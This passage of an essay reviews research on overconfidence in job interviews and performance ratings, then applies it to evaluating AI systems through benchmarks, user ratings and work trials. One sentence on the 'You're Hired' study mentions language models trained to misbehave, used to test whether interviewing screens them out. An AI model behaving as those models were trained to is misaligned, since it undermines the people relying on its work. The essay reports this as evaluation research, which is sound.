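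People who felt well informed were not reliably more accurate. In the first study, neither of the two ratings was related to accuracy. In the second, viewers who thought they could infer a lot about the person tended to predict less accurately, while those who thought they had obtained valuable information tended to predict more accurately. But even among viewers who agreed that the information was valuable, predictions correlated with the outcome at only 0.29.

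In the third study, 169 students read a description of the first experiment and ranked the types of interview, along with no interview, by how much they would want each for making the most accurate predictions. The most common ranking put free questions first, then truthful closed answers, random answers and no interview. Of the students, 96 (57%) ranked a random interview above no interview, and 68 (40%) did the reverse. These rankings are better evidence of a mistaken belief than a survey of what people like, because the students were told to consider only accuracy. A random interview still shows how a student talks and dresses, so preferring it to no interview wasn't absurd, though the first study gave no sign that these things helped.

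### How far the student experiments reach

The first study had 76 interviewers but only seven grades to predict, from five interviewees. Counting each grade once, earlier and later GPA correlate at 0.62, but leaving out a single grade can move the correlation to between 0.48 and 0.84. With different interviewees, earlier GPA might have been a much weaker predictor, as it was in the second study, which had only eight interviewees. Interviews still reduced accuracy in an analysis that pooled both studies and adjusted for differences between interviewees, but nearly all of the reduction came from the first study.

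Another weakness is that participants always predicted the interviewed student's GPA before the other student's. They received no feedback in between, so they had little chance to learn from the first prediction, but some may have approached the second differently after spending 20 minutes thinking about grades.

Students with no training in interviewing may also be worse at it than managers. Their correlation of 0.31 is higher than the average validity of unstructured job interviews, but grades are easier to predict than job performance. Few employers have one piece of information as good as earlier GPA was here, so most have less accuracy to lose from dilution.

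Most interviews aren't restricted to closed questions. Interviewers who could ask anything predicted no better, so the restriction doesn't explain the poor predictions. It does limit the finding about sensemaking, since a candidate can't use a rule about letters to describe a past project. The experiment shows that interviewers treat meaningless yes and no answers as informative, but not whether they would notice that a longer answer made no sense.

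### Stated confidence and lost bets

Agreement on a four-point scale is a rough measure of confidence. Kausel, Culbertson and Madrid (2016), in *Overconfidence in personnel selection*, studied overconfidence itself. For choices between two candidates, researchers usually measure overconfidence by subtracting the share of correct choices from average stated confidence.

In two of their three studies, Kausel and colleagues recruited people responsible for hiring. Participants saw pairs of profiles based on real airline employees and tried to choose the better performer, according to Scientific American's *Interviews May Lead Us Astray When Hiring Someone*. Everyone saw scores on tests of intelligence and conscientiousness. Some also saw scores from an unstructured interview, and their choices matched the employees' actual performance less often. In both studies, the participants who saw interview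 scores were also more overconfident.

In the third study, undergraduates could bet points on their choices. Scientific American reports that those who saw interview scores were more overconfident and lost more of their bets. Betting gives people a reason to think about how sure they are, because they lose points when they are wrong. An employer makes a comparable bet by skipping a reference check or offering a high salary to a candidate who seems certain to succeed.

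These participants saw the interview only as a number that someone else had assigned, so sensemaking during an interview can't explain their mistakes. Niessen, Kausel and Neumann (2022), in *Using narratives and numbers in performance prediction*, report that the loss of accuracy in the 2016 research was associated with giving the interview score too much weight and the test scores too little. Having one person conduct the interview and another make the decision would therefore not necessarily solve an employer's problem.

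The size of the loss depends partly on whose records the researchers used. The profiles described the airline's existing employees. If the airline had hired them partly because of their interviews, the scores would predict performance less well for them than for applicants, for the same reasons as at Google. In that case, the participants may have trusted a score that would have been more useful in real hiring. That would excuse some of their choices, but it wouldn't explain why seeing the score also made them overconfident.

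Niessen and colleagues then tested a popular explanation for confidence in interviews: people find a story about a person more persuasive than a number. They asked 68 first-year psychology students in the Netherlands to predict the academic results of applicants to their own degree. For each applicant, a student saw school grades, an admission test score and a personal statement. The statement came in one of three forms: the original text, a score the student had given it about a week earlier, or a score from someone else. The researchers told the students that the grades and the test were good predictors and the statement was a poor one, and paid them up to five euros for accuracy.

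The students considered the text more informative than the scores and gave it somewhat more weight. But reading it made them no more confident, and their predictions were no less accurate. They also gave their own scores exactly as much weight as other people's, contrary to a suggestion by Kahneman. The experiment was large enough to detect only differences of about 0.43 standard deviations or more, and it had no condition without a personal statement. It therefore doesn't contradict the finding that adding weak evidence does harm. But it is evidence against the idea that the narrative form causes overconfidence, at least when the narrative is a page of text rather than an in-person interview.

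### The illusion of validity

Kahneman had encountered the problem long before these experiments, as a psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he describes assessing candidates for officer training with a colleague. Eight men who didn't know one another had to get themselves and a long log over a wall without letting the log touch the wall or the ground. Kahneman and his colleague watched who took charge and who sulked or gave up, and felt that they had seen each man's character. Every few months, they learned how their candidates were doing at the officer school. Their forecasts had been little better than guesses, yet they felt just as sure about the next group. Kahneman named this feeling the illusion of validity.

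He gives no correlations and was writing more than 50 years after the events, so his account is weak evidence of how inaccurate the forecasts were, though it is good evidence of how the confidence felt to him. The forecasts were also judged against success at a training school, which may not match success as an officer.

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained that people are more confident when pieces of evidence agree, but that evidence often agrees because it repeats the same information. Suppose that two assessments each have a validity of 0.40. If they are uncorrelated, the best combination has a validity of 0.57. If they correlate at 0.70, it has a validity of only 0.43, hardly more than either one alone. The correlated pair will agree about most candidates, while the uncorrelated pair will often conflict. An employer who relies on agreement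 will therefore trust the less accurate pair more. Similarly, an interviewer's impressions that a candidate is warm, articulate and confident may agree because all three come from the candidate's fluent manner.

In 1955, the army assigned Kahneman to improve its interview for combat recruits. Interviewers had been talking to each recruit for 15 to 20 minutes and forming a general impression, which had proved almost useless for prediction. He had them ask factual questions about six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and score each trait from 1 to 5 before moving to the next. The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots. As a concession, he told them to close their eyes at the end, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give one more score.

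Kahneman reports that the sum of the six scores predicted commanders' later ratings much better than the old interviews had, though still far from perfectly. To his surprise, the final score, which interviewers gave with their eyes closed, did as well as the sum. He concluded that intuition can be useful after facts have been collected in a disciplined way. He again gives no figures, and the final score may have done well because interviewers who had just written down six numbers were roughly averaging them rather than relying on intuition.

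### Credit for easy conditions

A good record can mislead an evaluator, just as a good interview can. Correspondence bias is the tendency to explain what people do by their character or ability and to give too little weight to their circumstances. *Correspondence Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2010) reports three experiments in which evaluators favoured candidates whose high marks came simply from lenient grading.

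In a follow-up, *Inflated Applicants*, the same team (Swift, Moore and colleagues, 2013) tested professionals. They used a simple model in which a result is the sum of a person's ability and the ease of the conditions, so an evaluator should estimate ability by subtracting the ease from the result. Earlier experiments had often hidden how much the conditions mattered, so participants understandably neglected them. Here they showed evaluators both the result and the ease of the conditions.

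Twenty-three admissions staff at a selective American university, with more than five years' experience on average, judged nine fictional applicants to a business school and could admit four. They saw each applicant's GPA and the average GPA at that applicant's college. The instructions described the colleges as similar in quality and selectivity, so a higher average GPA meant only that the college graded more leniently. The table shows the share of applicants admitted.

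| College | GPA 0.3 below the college average | GPA at the average | GPA 0.3 above the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict marking (average 2.4) | 0% | 9% | 26% |
| Medium (average 3.0) | 4% | 57% | 87% |
| Lenient marking (average 3.6) | 30% | 91% | 96% |

A weak student from a lenient college had a slightly better chance of admission than a strong student from a strict one. The admission rate rose by 60 percentage points over a range of 1.2 grade points in college averages, or 50 per grade point. It rose by 58 percentage points over a range of 0.6 grade points in performance relative to the college, or 97 per grade point. The two effects per grade point would have been equal if staff had ignored the averages, and the first would have been zero if they had corrected fully for marking standards. They corrected for about half of the difference. Yet when the researchers asked how important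 a college's average was compared with the applicant's own GPA, the typical answer was that they mattered equally, which is the right rule.

An experiment on promotion is closer to a performance review. Swift and colleagues asked 129 executives, who had taken part in an average of 14 promotion decisions, to imagine running an airline and to rate 12 airport managers. Historically, 85% of flights had left on time at half of the airports and 70% at the other half. The executives saw results for the five years before each manager took over and the five years after. Some managers had raised punctuality by five percentage points, some had left it unchanged and some had let it fall by five.

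For the same change in punctuality, the executives rated managers at the easy airports about 0.55 points more worthy of promotion on a scale from 1 to 7. Raising punctuality by five points rather than lowering it by five was worth about 2.6 rating points, much more than the effect of the 15-point difference between airports. By the same calculation as before, the executives corrected for about 85% of the airport's advantage. Experienced evaluators still made the error with the relevant history in front of them, but their error was much smaller than the admissions staff's.

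The executives rated managers at the punctual airport more highly than those at the unpunctual one even when both had lost five points. One defence of their ratings does not explain this. It holds that a five-point gain is more impressive at the punctual airport because it removes a third of the late departures there, compared with a sixth at the unpunctual one, but by that reasoning a five-point loss is also worse at the punctual airport.

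An online game removed this ambiguity. Participants reviewed six contestants who had guessed people's weights from photographs, and chose three to back in the next round. The researchers had randomly assigned three contestants to a strict standard, which counted a guess as right only if it came within 4 pounds, and the other three to an easy standard, which allowed 30 pounds. Participants knew this and could see every guess, yet 81% of the contestants they chose had been judged by the easy standard. The mistake made little difference in the next round, where the contestants they chose got 3.56 out of 10 guesses right, compared with 3.67 for the three most accurate contestants.

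Swift and colleagues also looked for the bias in real admissions decisions at four American business schools. Applicants from colleges with higher average grades were more likely to get in, even after adjusting for test scores, interview ratings, work experience, college ranking and other factors. An increase of one standard deviation in a college's average, about 0.2 grade points, raised the odds of a better outcome by about 19%. However, these colleges may have had stronger students in ways that the rankings don't measure. The effect was also smaller, and sometimes not significant, in the models that did not adjust for differences between the four business schools, so the experiments are better evidence of bias.

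Francesca Gino, a co-author of both papers, has faced allegations of data fabrication in other research. Her collaborators' records suggest that she neither collected nor analysed the data for the studies in either paper, according to a statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where they report who handled the data in papers they wrote with her.

Pu, Abel and Carpenter (2026) found a related error in *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals*. They had 926 Americans act as hiring managers and set wages for candidates who had taken a maths test. Some managers saw grades from B− to B+, and others saw the same three bands relabelled A− to A+. Both groups had nearly the same idea of the scores needed for each band, so they understood that the letters were equally informative. Yet the managers who saw A grades credited candidates with higher scores and offered them higher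 wages.

The managers relied more on the grade when it was an A, but they were equally sure of their estimates under both labels, so their confidence did not track this error. They also put about 75% of the weight on what they inferred from the grade and 25% on their prior beliefs about candidates, whereas the economists' statistical benchmark put most of the weight on the prior beliefs. Relying so heavily on one uncertain signal is a form of overconfidence in it, even though no manager had to state a probability that a particular candidate was good.

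Evaluators can even fail to account for conditions they created. *The Impact of Biased Feedback Strategies on Performance Judgments* describes evaluators who knew their interview questions were slanted, yet used the answers to judge the other person's performance. A supervisor who asks an employee only about what went wrong on a project could make the same mistake at the annual review.

### The gap in the evidence on performance reviews

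Researchers have measured overconfidence directly in several other professions. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites a study of physicians who were 88% confident in their diagnoses of pneumonia and right 20% of the time. It also cites a study in which American finance chiefs gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return for the year. The return fell within those ranges 33% of the time.

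The evidence on performance reviews includes no comparable figures on confidence. The executives in the airport experiment and the supervisors who forecast potential at the retail chain made mistaken judgements, but none of them said how sure they were.

How employers use ratings doesn't show whether supervisors trust them too much either. Most companies link pay to ratings, although few managers are satisfied with the system. A manager may distrust the system but be certain about her own team, or may doubt her own ratings but submit them because the company requires them. The case that supervisors are overconfident in their ratings is therefore mostly inferred from research on interviews and other kinds of judgement.

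An employer could test supervisors' confidence within one review cycle. Before a second supervisor rates the same staff, the first could take several pairs of employees and state the probability that the second will put each pair in the same order as she did. At an interrater reliability of 0.45, the average for ratings that employers collect for their own purposes, the two will agree on about 65% of random pairs. A supervisor who expects agreement on 90% of pairs is overconfident about how often others agree with her, though she could still be right about the employees.

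## Why experience does not correct the confidence

Einhorn and Hogarth's 1978 model, restated in their *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), explains why experience often doesn't bring managers' confidence in their hiring decisions into line with their accuracy. An employer sees how hires perform but almost never learns how rejected candidates would have done. The success rate among hires depends partly on the validity of the employer's judgement, but also on the base rate (the share of all applicants who would succeed) and the selection ratio (the share the employer hires). When most applicants could do the job, an interviewer with little skill can have an impressive record.

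### The record an interviewer sees

Suppose 500 people apply for 100 jobs, and 80% of the applicants would succeed if hired. The employer hires the 100 who do best in an unstructured interview with the average validity of 0.19. If interview scores and performance follow a normal distribution, about 87 of the hires succeed, compared with about 80 if the employer had picked at random. The interview added about seven successes, but the interviewer sees all 87 and can credit them to her judgement.

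The other 313 applicants who would have succeeded are among the 400 she rejected. *Why don't they learn* (2008), a reply to Highhouse's article on employers' reliance on intuition, suggests that managers probably assume their rejections were correct. An interviewer who assumed this would count 487 of her 500 judgements as correct. She had only 100 jobs to fill, so she had to turn away most of the good applicants whatever method she used. Her mistake would be to believe that the people she rejected would have failed, when 78% would have succeeded.

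The table shows how many of 100 hires succeed with other base rates and with a structured interview. In every case, the employer hires one applicant in five.

| Applicants who would succeed | Chosen at random | Unstructured interview (0.19) | Structured interview (0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 28 | 39 |
| 50% | 50 | 61 | 74 |
| 80% | 80 | 87 | 94 |

An interviewer who fills easy jobs after unstructured interviews has 87 successes per 100 hires, while one who fills harder jobs after structured interviews has 74. If both judge themselves by results, the one using the worse method will be more confident. Interviewers can also be underconfident. Where only 20% of applicants would succeed, an unstructured interview adds eight successes per 100 hires, slightly more than in the easy job, but the interviewer sees 72 failures and may give up on the method even though it helped. The model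 therefore predicts overconfidence mainly where most applicants could do the work.

An interviewer can't tell what her interviews add unless she knows the base rate, the share of people who would succeed if hired regardless of how they interviewed. Her employer could learn it only by hiring some people that way. Even if she knew it was 80%, chance would make it hard to compare her own hires' success rate with it. The margin of error around an expected 80% shrinks to seven percentage points only after about 125 hires, or 25 years at five hires a year.

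Laboratory experiments suggest that missing feedback alone does not greatly impair learning. In *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012) gave some participants feedback on every case and others only on the cases they accepted, as in hiring. People with full feedback performed best, but after 300 trials the difference was small. When half or more of the cases were good, participants who never saw the results of their rejections accepted fewer cases than those with full feedback. Simulations suggested that they may have been overconfident about the outcomes they didn't see. *Constructivist Coding*, published in *Psychological Science*, found that selective feedback did not impair performance. Its participants reconstructed their experience from general knowledge of the task rather than simply recording the outcomes they saw.

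Managers learn in worse conditions than these participants did. A manager who interviews 25 candidates a year would take 12 years to reach 300, and the feedback she gets on her hires is much harder to interpret.

### Results that the employer helps to produce

Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives them better service. If better service brings better tips, his predictions come true even if he can't judge customers at all. To test his judgment, he would have to serve some supposed bad tippers well and some supposed good ones badly, and risk losing income.

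Employers do something similar when they train and support the people they have chosen. Suppose an interview has no validity, but extra training raises the success rate of new hires from 80% to 87%. The interviewer's record then looks the same as if she had used an average unstructured interview without the training. Managers may also give better assignments or more of their time to the hires who impressed them most in interviews. Interview scores would then correlate with performance even if they had measured nothing about the candidates. The same correlation would appear in a validation study unless the researchers had hidden the scores from the managers. An employer could run the waiter's experiment by assigning mentors or the best projects at random, though some would go to people it expected less of.

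The manager who chose a new employee often also rates the employee's work, and a low rating would mean admitting that she chose badly. In the example, 13 of the 100 hires fail. If she rates about half of those 13 as successes, she counts 93 or 94 successes, as many as a structured interview would have produced. A rater who took no part in the hiring may have other biases but has no hiring decision to defend.

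According to *Why don't they learn*, it can also take a year or more to see how well a new employee performs, and human resources managers don't always hear what became of the people they helped to hire. By then, many other things have affected the outcome. At a validity of 0.19, interview scores account for less than 4% of the variation in performance. When a hire fails, the manager can usually find a cause she could not have foreseen, such as a difficult client or an illness in the family. She has less reason to look for luck when a hire succeeds.

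People underrate luck even where statistics are plentiful. Highhouse cites a study in which knowledgeable baseball fans overestimated by a factor of 75 how much skill, rather than chance, determines whether a player gets a hit in a single at-bat.

### When intuition becomes skilled

Some professionals do learn from experience. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for expecting this. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens later. People must also be able to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Kahneman and Klein agreed on these conditions although Kahneman had mostly studied errors in intuitive judgement and the psychologist Gary Klein had studied people whose intuition works, such as fire crew commanders.

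Some nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but when researchers asked them about particular cases, they identified a range of signs, a few of which are the opposite of the signs in adults. Illness produces early symptoms, and a nurse soon learns whether she was right.

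Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician in the early 20th century who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues but didn't wash his hands in between, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true. Hogarth calls such environments "wicked". A manager who gives the best assignments to the hires she liked most works in a milder version of this environment, because those assignments can help the hires succeed and so seem to confirm her judgment.

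Hiring meets neither condition well. Unstructured interviews provide weak cues. Highhouse cites evidence that interviewers agree so little after them that their judgements could never explain more than 10% of the variation in performance, a correlation of about 0.32. The validity of structured interviews shows that better cues exist, but Kahneman and Klein argue that people are worse than statistical methods at finding weak cues and using them consistently. Most managers also hire too few people to get much practice. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants but poor performance among stockbrokers, college admissions officers and personnel selectors.

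High-volume recruitment comes closer to meeting the conditions for learning from experience. A call-centre firm can know within weeks which new hires have left, and its recruiters interview far more people than most managers do. But the recruiters can learn from these departures only if someone tells them who left.

Highhouse reports that experience does not improve the predictions of human behaviour made by clinicians, parole boards, admissions committees and others. He also cites a 1996 study in which differences in validity between interviewers were no larger than chance would produce. That study used a structured interview, so interviewers who choose their own questions may differ more.

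Interviewers can be skilled at one part of their work and unskilled at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. For example, an interviewer sees at once whether a question has put a candidate at ease, so she can become very good at getting people to talk. If she then assumes she is equally good at predicting their job performance, that skill adds to her overconfidence.

A supervisor writing an annual review has better evidence than an interviewer, because she has seen months of the employee's work, but she gets even less feedback on her accuracy. Nothing that happens later shows that last year's 4 should have been a 3. People react to how generous the score was, so if she learns from their reactions, she will learn to be lenient.

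Forecasts of an employee's potential are easier to check against later work. At the North American retail chain described earlier, supervisors could see the results within a year, but they evidently did not correct their forecasts for women in general after seeing individual women outperform their potential scores.

Researchers largely accept these limits on learning. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under conditions that can be specified. Kahneman and Klein conclude that an employer should judge an expert's intuition by the environment and the expert's chances to learn it, because people without skill can feel just as sure.

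### Motives for relying on judgement

Poor feedback explains how a manager can sincerely overrate interviews. Managers may also prefer them for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as autonomy. In *Need for Autonomy and Resistance to Standardized Employee Selection Practices*, Nolan and Highhouse (2014) ran two experiments with an imaginary hiring decision. Participants thought that a structured interview and a formula for combining scores left them less autonomy than free conversation and intuition did. Varying the autonomy that the standardised methods allowed affected whether participants intended to use them.

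Another motive is to be seen as an expert. Meehl (1986) suggested that professionals resist standardised methods for fear of making their own judgement look less valuable. Nolan, Carter and Dalal (2016), in *Threat of Technological Unemployment*, found support for this in two studies. Practitioners received less credit for a hiring decision when they had used a structured interview or a formula. They also expected this, and the expectation affected which methods they intended to use.

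In *Threat of Technological Unemployment, Use Intentions, and the Promotion of Structured Interviews*, Nolan, Dalal and Carter (2020) then asked 360 American workers with hiring experience to imagine hiring an assistant and compare the two kinds of interview side by side. The table shows their average answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Belief about using the interview | Unstructured | Structured |
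|---|---|---|
| Others would see the outcome as my doing | 4.17 | 2.85 |
| It would threaten my professional worth | 2.21 | 2.80 |
| I would use it | 3.28 | 2.98 |

The preference for unstructured interviews was small. When the researchers adjusted for beliefs about credit and threat, participants instead favoured the structured interview by 0.33 points. Worries about credit may therefore have outweighed a preference for structured interviews that people would otherwise have had. But participants reported all these beliefs in one sitting, so the analysis can't establish which of them caused the others.

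The researchers also tested whether evidence changes people's preferences. Among participants who received no further information, 36% preferred the structured interview. Six other groups read that it predicts performance better, that it offers more legal protection, or both, and between 43% and 60% of each group preferred it. Only the group at 60% differed clearly from the first, and with so many comparisons, even that difference may be partly due to chance. The groups told about prediction read that structured interviews explain 32% of the variation in performance. That implies a validity of 0.57, which is higher than today's estimate of 0.42.

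Accountability can push managers away from standardised methods or toward them. Highhouse cites research in which people considered physicians less competent if they diagnosed ankle injuries with a computer's help. But Nolan and colleagues cite studies in medicine and accounting which found that standardised methods reduce blame as well as credit. They also told some participants about a review of court cases in which employers successfully defended all the hiring discrimination cases involving structured interviews, but only 59% of those involving unstructured ones. A manager who mainly fears a lawsuit should therefore prefer structured interviews.

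These motives don't require overconfidence. A manager could know that her interviews predict little and still hold them because she enjoys the freedom or wants the credit. The remedy would then be different too. Neumann, Niessen and Meijer (2021), in *Implementing evidence-based assessment and selection in organizations*, reviewed 21 articles on what encourages people to adopt evidence-based assessments. Practitioners were more likely to use them if they had received training and had a say in the design, and less inclined to if they expected others to disapprove.

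The review also found that people who received feedback on outcomes used evidence-based decision rules less, which suggests that more feedback may not cure overconfidence. Performance is hard to predict, so even the best formula is often wrong, and feedback makes its errors obvious.

### Holding interviews and trusting them

Defenders of the unstructured interview point to benefits other than prediction. Dana and colleagues acknowledge that candidates may feel more committed after an interview and be more likely to accept an offer. Candidates can also ask about the work and withdraw if it doesn't suit them, which helps the employer even if the interviewer learns nothing. It is less clear how much candidates value meeting a person, since most call-centre applicants in the Philippines preferred an AI interviewer when given the choice.

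These benefits justify holding a conversation but not trusting the impression it leaves. Dana and colleagues argue that an interview held for other purposes can still do harm, because the impression can dilute better evidence. An employer can avoid this by deciding before the conversation, or by having someone with no part in the decision meet the candidate.

Some defend interviews on the grounds that an interviewer may catch a rare but decisive fact, known as a "broken leg". Highhouse describes a 1971 test by Robyn Dawes, who studied a four-person committee that selected graduate students. Dawes built a formula that imitated how the committee weighed applicants' credentials. The formula's predictions correlated with the students' later success at 0.25, and the committee's own judgements at 0.19. The part of those judgements that the formula didn't capture, including any broken legs, correlated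 at only 0.01. The committee's insights beyond the formula therefore did not improve its predictions in general. But a fact that matters for one candidate in 100 would hardly affect a correlation, so the test provides little evidence about such rare cases.

The value of catching such cases depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates would do serious harm. An interviewer spots six of them but also wrongly suspects 10% of the others, or 99 people. If the employer rejects everyone she suspects, it turns away more than 16 harmless candidates for each dangerous one. An employer with plenty of good applicants might accept that to keep out an embezzler, though real interviewers would probably spot fewer than 60% of the dangerous candidates. This defence can justify holding an interview and following up on whatever seems wrong, but not rejecting someone on a feeling.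 An employer that knows which facts would disqualify a candidate can instead check for them directly, through references, records or a set question.

An interview with low validity can also be worth its cost. The average gain in performance per hire is the validity multiplied by the average interview score of those hired, with both the gain and the score measured in standard deviations. That average score is 1.40 if an employer hires the top fifth of candidates. If one standard deviation of performance is worth $20,000 a year, an unstructured interview gains 0.19 × 1.40 × $20,000, or about $5,300 per hire per year, over choosing at random, and a structured one gains about $11,800. If the employer interviews five people for each job at $100 each, even the unstructured interview returns about ten times its cost in the first year.

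The gain is much smaller for an employer that already has ability test scores. Adding an unstructured interview raises the combined validity only from 0.31 to 0.32, which is worth about $280 per hire per year. This is less than the $500 the interviews cost, although they could still pay for themselves if the employee stayed two years. Adding a structured interview is worth about $4,200 a year.

Higher stakes increase these gains but don't make the interview more accurate. They may not make interviewers more realistic about its accuracy either, since Einhorn and Hogarth report that larger payoffs don't necessarily reduce extreme overconfidence. Unlike the other defences, this defence justifies some trust in the interviewer's impression, in proportion to its validity. An employer who knows nothing else about two finalists should choose the one who did better in an unstructured interview, and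 expect such choices to be wrong 44% of the time.

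## The argument from hiring people to evaluating AI

A company that wants a language model to do part of someone's job has to predict how well the model will perform, much as an employer does with a job candidate. Several writers have compared the two tasks, though they disagree about how good an example hiring sets.

In *Evaluations are all we need*, an early 2024 essay on his blog Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan argues that hiring is unreliable yet "far ahead" of the methods for telling whether a language model can do a job. He says employers check a candidate's literacy, specialist knowledge, reasoning, capacity to learn and ability to work with others, and hope that the person can then do the work. AI benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing systems, mostly cover knowledge and reasoning. Krishnan thinks employers can infer job performance from these checks because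 people are reasonably alike. Someone who knows accounting standards, can balance books and has a degree can probably work as an accountant. Nobody had enough experience with language models to know which of their abilities go together. He therefore wanted to "interview" AI systems separately for each job, testing the whole system, including the prompts, the data and any other software. He expected this to be tedious and, at best, about as accurate as hiring.

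Krishnan's claim that hiring is ahead of AI evaluation is an impression. He says about 20% of hires are bad, but he doubts that figure and has no equivalent for AI. Even if it were right, we could infer little about employers' skill from it without knowing what share of applicants were suitable.

*Giving your AI a Job Interview* (2025), by the management professor Ethan Mollick, treats hiring as a model of rigour. Companies hire people carefully, especially those who will advise many others, but often choose an AI model from its public benchmark scores. Mollick wants them to write realistic tasks from their own work, run each one several times and have experts assess the results. He accepts that individuals can rely on informal impressions, or "vibes", and he himself asks every new image model for a picture of an otter on a plane.

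One reader commented that Mollick showed "boundless optimism" about corporate rigour, and the research on hiring supports that criticism. Human resources executives rated the unstructured interview above every written test they were asked about. Mollick's distinction between individuals and organisations is easier to defend. Someone who uses a model for her own programming can learn from quick feedback, because she soon sees whether the code runs and can switch models if it doesn't. She gets no such feedback when she asks for a summary of a document she hasn't read. An organisation that chooses badly repeats the mistake across thousands of tasks, and the person who chose the model may never see the results.

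Benn Stancil's essay *WAC* (2026) compares AI benchmarks with the brainteasers that Google stopped using in interviews. Stancil prefers the method of the software company Linear, which pays finalists to work with its team on a real project for two to five days. A job depends on colleagues, internal tools and company habits, and a standard test leaves these out. Stancil proposes judging each AI product by how much better it is than an easy alternative, such as a general-purpose AI agent connected to the company's own data. This is close to incremental validity. But Linear's evidence for work trials is its own experience, and the research on people doesn't show that work samples predict job performance better than structured interviews.

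### The premises and the conclusion

Combined with the research on people, these essays suggest the following argument:

1. Short conversations and other people's ratings are poor measures of how well someone works.
2. People judge AI systems by similar means.
3. Evaluators of AI have less information about how their choices turn out.
4. Confident verdicts on what an AI system can do therefore need wider margins of error.

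The research supports the claim about conversations mainly when the conversations are unstructured. Whether the research counts against a particular way of evaluating AI depends on which way of evaluating people it resembles.

| Way of judging an AI system | Nearest method for people | Finding about people |
|---|---|---|
| Informal chat | Unstructured interview | Validity of 0.19 |
| The same job-related questions for every model, scored on a fixed scale | Structured interview | Validity of 0.42 |
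| Benchmark of exam questions | Ability test or job knowledge test | Validity of 0.31 or 0.40 |
| Realistic task | Work sample | Validity of 0.33 |
| Opinion of users or managers | Performance rating | Two supervisors' ratings correlate at about 0.65 in research and 0.45 in ordinary reviews |

An informal chat with a model has the main faults of an unstructured interview. The user asks each model different questions and forms a general impression, and a fluent answer may impress her even if it is wrong. But a job candidate usually describes work in an interview, while a model asked for a letter or a program produces it. A chat can therefore be a small, unsystematic work sample. *My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024) shows how to make it systematic. Carlini turned his own past requests to language models into nearly 100 tests, which he could repeat with every new model, and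 scored most answers by running the code. He describes the result as a benchmark for himself rather than a measure of general ability.

In the evidence on hiring people, exams predict job performance better than their critics suggest. An employer who could use only an ability test or an unstructured interview should choose the test, although, as Mollick points out, nobody would hire a vice-president solely on SAT scores.

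Realistic tasks allow the most direct comparison, because an employer can give people and machines the same work. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) describes a three-day trial for machine learning contractors, which the organisers also gave to agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The agents scored between 30% and 40% on the same criteria as the contractors, too low for a recommendation. The human trials took place in summer 2025, and both models are now old.

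User opinions often take the form of Elo ratings, a chess scoring system in which models gain or lose points as people choose between their answers. Krishnan found it strange that GPT-4 and a much weaker open model had ratings within 10% of each other. But only the difference in points matters, not the percentage. On the usual scale, a model with 1,200 points should win 67% of comparisons with one that has 1,080, although their ratings differ by only 10%. Krishnan's more serious objection is that chess players all play the same game, while one user wants help with tax and another wants code, so an average of their preferences may suit neither.

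In *You're Hired*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had one language model interview 32 others over several turns, score them and choose the top four for a team. In half of the 12 combinations of task and teamwork method, the chosen team scored lower than the average of five random teams. With a pool of ten models that were more alike, interviewing beat the random average in nine of the 12 combinations. Interviewing was also the best method tested for keeping out models trained to misbehave. The results may understate what an interview can reveal about a single model, because the interviewer was a small model and individually strong models don't always make a strong team.

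### Whether a score means the same thing for a machine

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, reject the use of human tests to attribute human traits to AI. Psychologists develop a test by checking how its questions relate to a trait in a particular population, and those relations may not hold for anyone or anything outside it. The condition that would justify the transfer is measurement invariance. If X is the score, ξ the trait and g the group, it requires

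F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the distribution of scores. Among test-takers with the same level of the trait, people and machines should get the same spread of scores. A model that met the questions during training breaks this condition, because it scores higher than an equally able person who has not seen them.

The error can go unnoticed in a personality questionnaire. Many questionnaires pair opposed statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring of one. A model that gives the same answer to every statement will therefore score near the middle of the scale, where the average person also scores. A researcher could mistake this for a human-like personality.

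Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make a related argument about exams. People misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in the definition and in every poem. An examiner can therefore choose a few questions that only a person who understands the concept would answer correctly. The same questions are sure to work for a language model only if any misunderstanding it might have is one that people also have. In tests, seven models, including GPT-4o, defined concepts correctly 94% of the time, but when they then had to produce or edit an example, they failed about 40% of the time. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but a correct definition is still weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person.

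Anthropic met the problem in its own hiring. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a test for engineers who make code run faster on AI chips. Candidates had four hours, later two, to speed up a program on a simulated chip. About 1,000 people took the test, and Hume reports that it predicted job performance well, though he gives examples rather than a correlation. Then Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best score any human had achieved in two hours. In January 2026, Hume wrote that the company's engineers still had plenty to do, including difficult debugging, designing systems and checking that they worked. A high score had been a sign of those skills in people, but in the model it was direct evidence only of skill at the kind of task in the test.

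According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.5 beat every human candidate when Anthropic ran several attempts and kept the best, an option no applicant had. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time. The comparison with applicants is therefore unequal, but the result is relevant to a customer who can also run several attempts and recognise the best one.

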